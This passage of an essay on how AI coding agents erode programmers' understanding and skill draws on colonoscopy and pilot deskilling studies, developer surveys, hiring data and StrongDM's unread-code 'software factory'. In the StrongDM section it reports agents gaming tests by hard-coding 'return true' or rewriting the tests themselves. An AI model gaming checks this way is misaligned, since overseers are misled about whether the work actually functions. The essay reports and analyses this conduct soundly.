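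The participants also had a written description of what their program should do, which they could assume was complete. This made the tests fair, but it also meant that the code had no history, so the tests could not show whether people forget the history of their code.

Finally, all four experiments tested only individuals, whereas Storey treats cognitive debt as a property of teams. Averaging individual scores wouldn't show how much a team understands, because three programmers who each understand 40% of a system may together understand all of it or only the same 40%.

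### Reviewing code that someone else prompted for

In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who searched for errors in programs they had not seen before missed a third of them and took about twice as long to find each one as people who had prompted for the code themselves. They had read what each program was supposed to do but had not helped produce it, and a language model had written it for two of the three tasks. A programmer who reviews a colleague's AI-written change is in much the same position, so a team that plans its reviews around how quickly the prompter can check a change will leave the reviewer too little time.

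Real reviewers may miss more errors than the participants did. The participants knew the code contained errors, while a reviewer who rarely finds one may grow complacent. The planted errors were also simple slips, which are easier to recognise than an agent's wrong guess about what the shop needs. But real reviewers can run the code and usually know the system around it.

Reviewers have always had to read code they did not write, but they could usually ask the author about it, which may no longer work as well. In Balepur and colleagues' study, people who had used an agent picked the right purpose for pieces of their own code only 63% of the time, minutes after finishing. A colleague who doesn't know the answer may just pass the reviewer's question on to the agent. Before approving a change, a reviewer could ask the colleague to explain, without the agent, what its main parts are for and what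 would break if someone removed them. Nobody has tested whether this improves reviews, but it takes only a few minutes and would show whether the colleague understands the code.

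## Skill loss observed in medicine and aviation

Medicine and aviation offer some of the best evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill once they rely on a machine, because hospitals record what doctors find in each examination and flight simulators record how pilots fly.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

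In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this rate to study 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

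The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4%), a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed them in about six more patients per hundred.

The groups differed slightly. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas more than twice as often in patients over 60. On the other hand, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age group and sex. But the centres had not recorded a reason for examining more than a third of the patients, so other differences may remain.

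The doctors also became busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed time to examine people on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have hurried, or the people on the waiting lists may have been healthier. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

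The examinations with AI give some support to these explanations. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, they should still have done well with AI, whereas a change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without it. But relying on AI could also lower both rates if doctors searched less thoroughly even when it was on.

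Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the whole decline, while the drop among the 14 men could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. But regression to the mean alone would tend to raise rates at the weaker centres, and those slipped too.

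Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They kept doing colonoscopies throughout, and three months is a short time to forget how. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without AI. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may still partly wait for one to appear on days when the system is off. Such complacency might disappear soon after the tool was withdrawn.

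### Do the effects last?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure correlates with adenoma detection but isn't the same thing.

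| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, who still had AI on other days | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced Norwegian doctors, after AI was gone | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced Norwegian doctors, after AI was gone | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone.

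Their trial doesn't rule out skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year of extra practice could have hidden a loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group also includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

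A longer study in Japan found no decline either. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection rates without AI held steady, and doctors who started with high rates improved.

But detection rates may not measure the skill that matters most. A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to the AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous adenomas, but the study was too small to be sure.

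The evidence that AI has made doctors less skilled therefore comes from one study, whose result has several competing explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in that study. Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it.

In one of those letters, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be reallocating their skill, for example by spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the intestine. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI fails.

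Some skills may stop being necessary. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he told Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, that they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, and patients might still need open surgery for the other complications.

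### Why fear is weak evidence

In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of the American doctors and 70% of the American nurses surveyed were concerned about deskilling. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer sells reference products that clinicians use to check medical information, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

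The share of doctors who worry depends heavily on the question. The 88% in the American Medical Association's larger survey, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, includes doctors who were only "mildly" concerned about skill loss. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that only a quarter of 124 doctors in a study of colonoscopy AI at American veterans' hospitals worried about relying on it too much. Doctors who use a particular tool may worry less because they know it better than people who are thinking about AI in general, or because they have grown complacent.

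A doctor would also find it very hard to notice her own decline. She would need to compare about 820 examinations from before with 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues had about 42 per doctor from the first three months. Many of the worried doctors are probably responding to what they have read or what they see in their colleagues. Their worry may make them willing to practise without AI, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone has lost a skill, and a doctor who isn't worried could be getting worse without knowing it.

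### Airline pilots in a simulator

Pilots have used automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots about five hours of tests in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying. They flew with different amounts of automation towards an airport that most of them didn't know. A second pilot carried out their requests but never pointed out mistakes.

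The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, though only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. When the pilots flew the arrival without these aids, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times. With full automation they strayed from the altitude once, and the difference in altitude errors could be due to chance.

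The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of where they were. The researchers took away the flight computer, which normally follows the route, so they had to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen could still tune the equipment, so they hadn't forgotten how it worked. But only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

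The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared their altimeter with the others in the cockpit. All five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who compared them.

This experiment can't prove that the pilots had become worse, because there was no earlier test of the same pilots. But its results fit an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees had kept their hand-eye skills well but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, picture the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations.

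Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does. They interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more errors in the navigation exercise (r = 0.56). Years of habitual inattention may have weakened their skills, as Bainbridge's argument would predict, but a pilot who was distracted that day would also have made more errors.

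### A sudden handover: Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that "inappropriate control inputs" then destabilised the aircraft, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

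The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it. The aircraft fell from cruising height into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (Flight Safety Foundation, 2012).

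People often cite the accident as an example of deskilling, but it had several causes. The European regulator had studied icing in such probes and decided not to make airlines replace them. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have helped the pilots recognise a stall. According to FlightGlobal, the BEA attributed the excessive control movements to the shock of the autopilot disconnecting, made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling needed at high altitude. Pilots who were never trained to fly by hand at that height could not have lost the skill through disuse.

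The accident is better evidence of how hard a sudden handover can be. Casner and colleagues gave their pilots a similar failure by making every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 identified the problem, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. They knew researchers were testing them in a simulator, so they were probably less startled than a crew over the Atlantic at night.

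### Practising without the machine

Aviation's main remedy is regular practice. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines in 2013 that flight data had shown "an increase in manual handling errors" and encouraged manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, for instance when the workload is low. The FAA repeated the advice in *SAFO 17007* (2017), a safety alert based on an industry working group's recommendations. Werfelman (2017) reports that the FAA wants crews to weigh the risks in deciding when to fly by hand.

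Both alerts are recommendations. The FAA later drew up a questionnaire, the *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask airlines how they had responded to the second. A paper from the ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise. By contrast, American rules bar pilots from flying on instruments after six months of inactivity, and airline pilots must pass regular checks, usually in a simulator.

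There is reasonable evidence that practice preserves skill, but less evidence that the FAA's advice has prevented accidents. In a study quoted in the ICAO paper, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that first officers on the Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty than those on the A320. The A340 is a long-haul aircraft, so its crews make fewer landings and get less practice. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and no trial seems to have randomly assigned some pilots to fly more by hand and then compared their safety.

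The kind of practice matters too. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. They recommend flying without the flight director, and practising navigation and diagnosis separately, perhaps on computer-based simulators. They also suggest that pilots could monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

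Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, was more cautious. He said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there is no established solution yet.

### How far this applies to programmers

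Programmers take over from agents far more often than pilots take over from a failing aircraft, which gives programmers practice. But taking over may mean only typing another instruction, and programmers will get less practice as agents improve.

The crew of Air France 447 had only minutes. Programmers also usually have more time, because they can often go back to an earlier version of the software. They can look up details they have forgotten, so a moderate loss of skill should do less harm in software than in a cockpit, except in systems that nobody can safely roll back.

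Feedback on mistakes is often worse in software than in flying. A pilot who drifts from the assigned altitude can see the error on a working altimeter, while a doctor who misses an adenoma may never find out. A program crash is obvious at once, but some software errors are as hard to notice as the missed adenoma. A benefits program that slightly underpays some claimants can run for years, and the reviewer who approved the faulty line gets no sign that she is becoming less careful.

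The pilots' results also suggest which programming skills are most at risk. Writing code depends much more on memory and reasoning than on trained movements, so it may fade more like navigation than like hand-flying. The pilots struggled to keep track of a system's state and to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and a programmer has to do both when an agent gets stuck. A team with little time for practice should probably spend it on those two tasks.

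Most programmers need no licence and never have to retake a test, so any checks on their skills are up to their employers. Twice a year, an employer could copy its software, plant a fault in the copy, and time how long its programmers take to find it without an agent. The fault should be of a new kind each time, since rehearsing familiar failures may not prepare people for others. The drills would take a few days a year, and nobody knows how well they would work, but they would at least give the employer a record of whether its programmers were getting slower.

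Software seems to have no long-run measurements of skill loss comparable to those in colonoscopy, let alone the decades of research on pilots. For evidence about programmers, Scientific American's overview of deskilling relies on Shen and Tamkin's single-session experiment. The closest parallel in office work may be a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, described in the same article. They found that when a firm removed an automated system its accountants had used for more than a decade, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

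Researchers could adapt the Norwegian design by testing programmers on unfamiliar faults before, during and after a year of working with agents. But many programmers already use agents every day, so it may be too late to measure how skilled they were before. An employer could instead randomly choose some of them to work without agents one day a week, and give everyone the same unaided test at the start and end of the year. That would show whether regular practice preserves skill.

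## What software workers report, and who is being hired

Most of the evidence about working programmers is self-reported, and companies with a commercial interest in the results paid for much of it.

### Surveys on reading AI-written code

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as changes written by people (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, VentureBeat). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

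The 26% is less alarming than it looks, because "very confident" was presumably the strongest of several possible answers and the other 74% probably includes people who were fairly confident. The question was also comparative, so a reviewer who skims everything could honestly answer that she understands both kinds of code equally well.

The answers about daily practice are more informative. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. If these answers are typical, developers in most firms still read most AI-generated code at least partly, but often don't fully understand it.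 Kerner gives no comparable figures from before coding agents, when reviewers also skimmed long changes.

In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written. People may also read that code, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking the flags catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed. If an agent misinterprets a request when writing code, it may well make the same mistake when reviewing it.

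The research firm Coleman Parkes ran another survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the survey found that agents had sped up writing code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. In the LeadDev survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck. Each survey found the main bottleneck roughly where its sponsor sells a remedy. A sponsor can get such a result without dishonesty, simply through its choice of questions.

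A third company, the coding-agent vendor Augment Code, surveyed 218 people for *The State of AI-Native Engineering in 2026* (2026). Their most common concern was comprehension of the codebase, which 55% called a top worry. In all three surveys, understanding code had become harder to keep up with than producing it. Chen and Stratton's data from 718 firms, which didn't rely on opinions, suggest the same.

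### Losses and gains at Anthropic

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Survey respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, though more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it.

Several worried about losing their skills. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand used to involve reading documentation and code that didn't help solve it but taught the reader how the system worked, whereas Claude now goes straight to the problem. Another said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but added that the skills could come back and were no longer needed. That may be right for experienced engineers, who have skills to recover.

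Others reported little or no loss, or a gain. One engineer said that testing ideas faster had sped up learning in some areas, and another had lost only minor skills such as making charts. A few felt free to think more about the product and its users. Many also began working outside their specialism. One engineer who normally works on the parts of software that users don't see built a complex user interface and told the surprised designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it."

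That increases what the engineer can deliver but, as with the consultants Wiles and colleagues studied, it may not increase the engineer's skill. There is a better case that engineers who spend more time on design and users' needs have gained a higher-level skill, because they are practising it. Anthropic didn't test whether they had improved.

Anthropic's engineers also had reasons to be positive, because they work for the company that sells Claude and the first question in its *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name. The company acknowledges that this may have inflated their assessments, and that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

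Developers who talk to journalists, by contrast, may be unusually unhappy with AI. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* quotes developers who feel that AI is de-skilling them. All are anonymous because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared their employers. They could speak more freely than Anthropic's staff, but the article includes a request for developers who are "being pressured to use AI" to get in touch, which is unlikely to attract those who are happy using it.

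Developers can misjudge their own work even when they have no reason to exaggerate. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers working on familiar code took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* notes that the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown figure is out of date. But developers who misjudge their speed, which they could check with a clock, can probably also misjudge a slow change in their skill.

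Self-reports are more reliable about habits than about learning. One senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but that they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. The engineer would have noticed getting fewer questions but could only guess how much the juniors were learning.

### Handing faults back to the agent

People who build coding agents use them especially heavily. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of these builders, 15 at large technology companies, and then surveyed 80 practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* One interviewee hadn't written any code in six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and might now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" on reading them.

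Some interviewees knew that they didn't understand their code. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one said, but felt there was no choice but to keep going. When such code fails, some developers ask the AI to fix it. One described asking it to analyse and fix a bug, then running regression tests, which check that existing features still work.

This can be the sensible choice each time, since the agent may take ten minutes to find a fault that would take a programmer a day in code she doesn't know. But the choice also affects what she will know when the next fault appears. Suppose the online shop's software has 100 parts, she understands 60 of them, and faults occur in parts at random. She understands a part after repairing it herself, but not after the agent repairs it.

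After 50 faults, she would understand about 76 parts if she had made every repair (100 − 40 × 0.99⁵⁰), but only about 36 if the agent had made them all (60 × 0.99⁵⁰). In the second case, the share of faults she could diagnose in familiar code would have fallen from six in ten to fewer than four in ten, giving her more reason to call the agent. She would also have missed 50 chances to practise debugging, and so be losing a skill she would need on any other system.

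This example exaggerates the speed of the decline, because real programmers would learn something from watching the agent's repairs. Lyu and colleagues conclude that handing faults back to AI increases dependence on it, but they didn't measure the increase. Tavantzis and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people who no longer understand their systems rely on AI for decisions they can't evaluate. They say researchers have yet to investigate this loop.

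The 76 practitioner sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed are also not fully independent of one another. Publication peaked in March 2026, with 16 sources, the month after a blog post by Storey brought the term "cognitive debt" into wider use. One source repeats, word for word, a sentence from Anthropic's study about how supervising Claude requires the skills that overusing it may erode. Tavantzis and colleagues excluded sources that only restated Storey's argument, but writers who read one another may still describe their experience in the same terms.

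Dependence on a coding agent does little harm as long as the agent keeps succeeding, but it becomes a serious problem if the agent can't repair an urgent fault or its maker raises the price. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees weren't worried, and compared agents to compilers. One, with 44 years in the industry, said that only the choice of abstractions, languages and tools had changed. But a developer with more than four decades' experience, commenting on Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, called coding agents "fundamentally different" from earlier tools.

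Only 53.9% of the builders who rated handing faults back in the survey considered it effective, the lowest figure of the study's 12 practices. More of them (67.1%) approved of keeping the specifications and tests from which an agent could regenerate the software. A team that does this no longer has to understand one particular version of the code, but it depends on AI just as much. It also needs a specification that includes reasons such as the shop's customs limit.

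### Remedies that practitioners propose

Practitioners have suggested many ways to keep understanding their code, but there is very little evidence on which of them work:

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Never generate more code than one can review in a sitting | No known trial |
| Explaining a change before merging it | An agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until she can explain it | Researchers have developed versions for learners; no known trial in working teams |
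| Recorded reasons | Each pull request notes why the team chose this approach | No known trial with AI-written code |
| Regular work without AI | An engineer solves a problem that Claude could have solved | No known trial with programmers |
| Agents that teach | The developer gets short lessons about the agent's changes | Prototype only |

Splitting code into small changes helps only if people can read the total amount. If an agent writes 2,000 lines a day and a reviewer can carefully read 400, splitting the work into twenty changes of 100 lines still leaves 1,600 lines she can't read carefully. The team would have to slow the agent down, which its managers may not want, or decide which changes to leave unread.

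CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. He said engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review can no longer skip review until their record improves. The policy saves reviewers' time for code such as payment logic. But someone has to recognise the risky changes, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny.

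Asking developers to explain a change without the agent's help tests their comprehension more directly. One source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review suggests a quarterly audit in which the team picks AI-written files that change often and tests whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using such scores to judge individuals, because people would then hide what they don't understand.

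Writing down the reasons for code takes little effort, but written reasons may not be enough to understand a large design, judging by the trouble Naur's group B had. Tavantzis and colleagues propose testing whether developers understand AI-written code better when they can see the reasons behind it.

Mehra and colleagues have built a prototype of a teaching agent called SHIELD. For every change, it makes the coding agent record its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD then compares the concepts in the change with a map of what the developer already knows, which it can initially build from code she wrote herself. If the coding agent has added exponential backoff and the map doesn't include it, SHIELD queues a question for her to answer when she likes. If she answers poorly, SHIELD gives her a short lesson and asks another question later.

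Accenture has shown SHIELD to people inside the company, and Mehra and colleagues call their feedback promising, but studies of whether developers learn from it are still to come. A developer with a deadline may never open the queue. SHIELD also favours ideas that carry over to other work, such as exponential backoff, so it may improve her general skill more than her understanding of the shop's software, including why the orders carry numbers.

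### Fewer beginners

None of these remedies helps people who never get a programming job. Programmers learn much of their skill on the job, so if firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will acquire that skill, even if those already employed keep theirs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and little of it from people leaving or losing their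 jobs.

The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in software alone doesn't explain it. They stress that they haven't shown AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argued that AI was a flawed explanation for an earlier version of these results. Rising interest rates are one alternative explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

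In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also found in *Generative AI* (2026), published by the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms that use AI intensively had about the same total employment as others, and fewer contracts were ending. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer vacancies to fill. If a firm normally replaces 15 leavers a year and only 12 leave, it will hire a fifth fewer people without cutting any jobs.

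Canadian results give less support to the idea that AI is responsible. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. However, according to redim.ca's *Studying computer science in Canada*, the growth in coding jobs was mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while employment of those under 30 stagnated.

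A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada found that unemployed workers in occupations highly exposed to AI were having more trouble finding jobs than others, but that their unemployment risk began rising in 2019, before generative AI was widely used.

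Young people have had a harder time getting hired in all three countries, and the countries' researchers disagree mainly about why. Someone who can't find a first programming job misses the same practice whether the cause is high interest rates or an agent now doing the work. But the cause affects how long the problem will last, since hiring should recover from a weak economy but might not from a lasting change in who does the work.

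Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment had grown for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. Many of those workers presumably acquired it in junior jobs like those now becoming scarcer. A firm has little reason to pay to train junior workers if it can hire experienced people from elsewhere, but if most firms stop training them, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire.

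## Checking code that no person has read

Some teams have deliberately stopped reading code and rely on other checks to find out whether it works. One of the strictest published examples comes from StrongDM, whose products control who can log in to a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a team of three engineers under rules that barred people from writing or reviewing code.

### StrongDM's software factory

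The team calls its method a software factory. People write specifications and descriptions of how customers will use the product. Agents then write code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. Suppose a test for the online shop checks that a function called `order_delivered` returns "true" after a payment. An agent can pass this test by writing `return true`, even if the parcel never arrives. If the test is stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite the test.

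The engineers therefore wrote what they call scenarios, which follow a user from start to finish. They often kept these outside the codebase to hide them from the agents writing the code. For the shop, a scenario might be "a customer pays while the warehouse computer is down and receives one toaster the next day". A language model judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user, and the satisfaction score is the share of runs it approves. If agents run 50 scenarios 20 times each and the model approves 970 of the 1,000 runs, the score is 97%. Repeated runs are useful because some of StrongDM's software contains a language model and can behave differently each time.

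The software also has to work with outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. The team had agents build working copies of six of these services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without paying fees, hitting usage limits or breaking anything real. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, reports that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. They also aimed to make each copy work with the software libraries programmers already use to connect to the real service.

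Simon Willison, an independent programmer who saw the factory in October 2025, thought the ban on human review was its most interesting rule. He compared the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. He was surprised that the method was used for security software, and he worried about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison estimated at about $20,000 a month.

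A simulated service can also lack behavior that the real service's documentation leaves out. The shop's warehouse sometimes receives a message without confirming it, and only one colleague knew this. A copy built from the warehouse's manual would confirm every message, so agents could run a million test orders through it without reproducing the error that can send a customer nine toasters.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, so the system judging the code may miss the same faults as the system that wrote it. It also argues that failures are hard to trace to a responsible person, and that customers would struggle to judge a vendor's satisfaction score because no industry standard defines a good one. The article accepts that agents may write better code than people, but its main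 concern is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

### What happened to other teams

McCarthy gives no figures on how often the factory's software failed in use. The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea was buying a whole company with established products, so the sale is weak evidence of the unread code's quality. Few other firms have publicly gone as far in leaving code unread. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, agents write about 70% of the software company's pull requests, and people still skim at least 80% of those.

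HumanLayer, which sells tools for programming with AI, stopped reading its code in July 2025 but later gave up the practice. Its chief executive described the attempt in a conference talk, *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026). Eventually the company's agents couldn't repair a fault, even with careful prompting and a way to reproduce it. The engineers had to work through code they had stopped reading three months earlier, while the site was down and users were angry. This is very close to the handover that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

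Horthy blames the way developers train coding models. A model attempts a programming task many times, and the training rewards the attempts that pass the tests. A clumsy design that passes earns the same reward as a good one, because the problems it causes appear only months later, when a change in one place breaks something in another. He thinks models have improved little in this respect, but concedes that he can't prove it without good benchmarks. His account concerns one company using the models of 2025, and he sells tools for people who want to stay more involved.

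A much larger project went better. Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, his program for running JavaScript, in another programming language, Rust. According to Willison, Sumner merged more than a million new lines after about eleven days. He relied on a test suite with a million checks and on AI reviewers that looked for faults. When something went wrong, he corrected the agents' process instead of the code. Anthropic, where Sumner works, has used the new version in Claude Code since June 2026. Sumner reports that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

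Bun had two advantages that most new software lacks. The old version already did what users wanted, so it served as a detailed specification. Its tests predated the agents' code and didn't depend on the programming language, so they could check both versions. HumanLayer, by contrast, was building a product whose requirements kept changing. Agents may therefore be safer to leave unsupervised when they reproduce known behaviour than when they must work out what the behaviour should be.

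### How much code a team can read

Teams that want to keep reading all their code may not have enough time. One of the builders Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that a week's changes might now come to 20,000 lines. Five programmers each working at that rate would change 20,000 lines a day between them. If a careful reader covers 300 lines an hour, reading those changes would take about 67 hours (20,000 ÷ 300), but five people working eight hours each have only 40 hours in total.

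The team could therefore read only about 60% of its changes, even if everyone did nothing but review. If each person spent two hours a day on review, the team would read 3,000 lines, or 15%.

The result depends on an assumed reading speed and on one person reading each line once. People can read repetitive code much faster than the rules for calculating a payment. At 600 lines an hour, the team would need 33 person-hours, which fits into the day but leaves almost no time for other work. For a project like Bun, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read a million lines at 300 lines an hour, or more than a year and a half of full-time reading. Even at 600 lines an hour, it would take about 1,700 hours.

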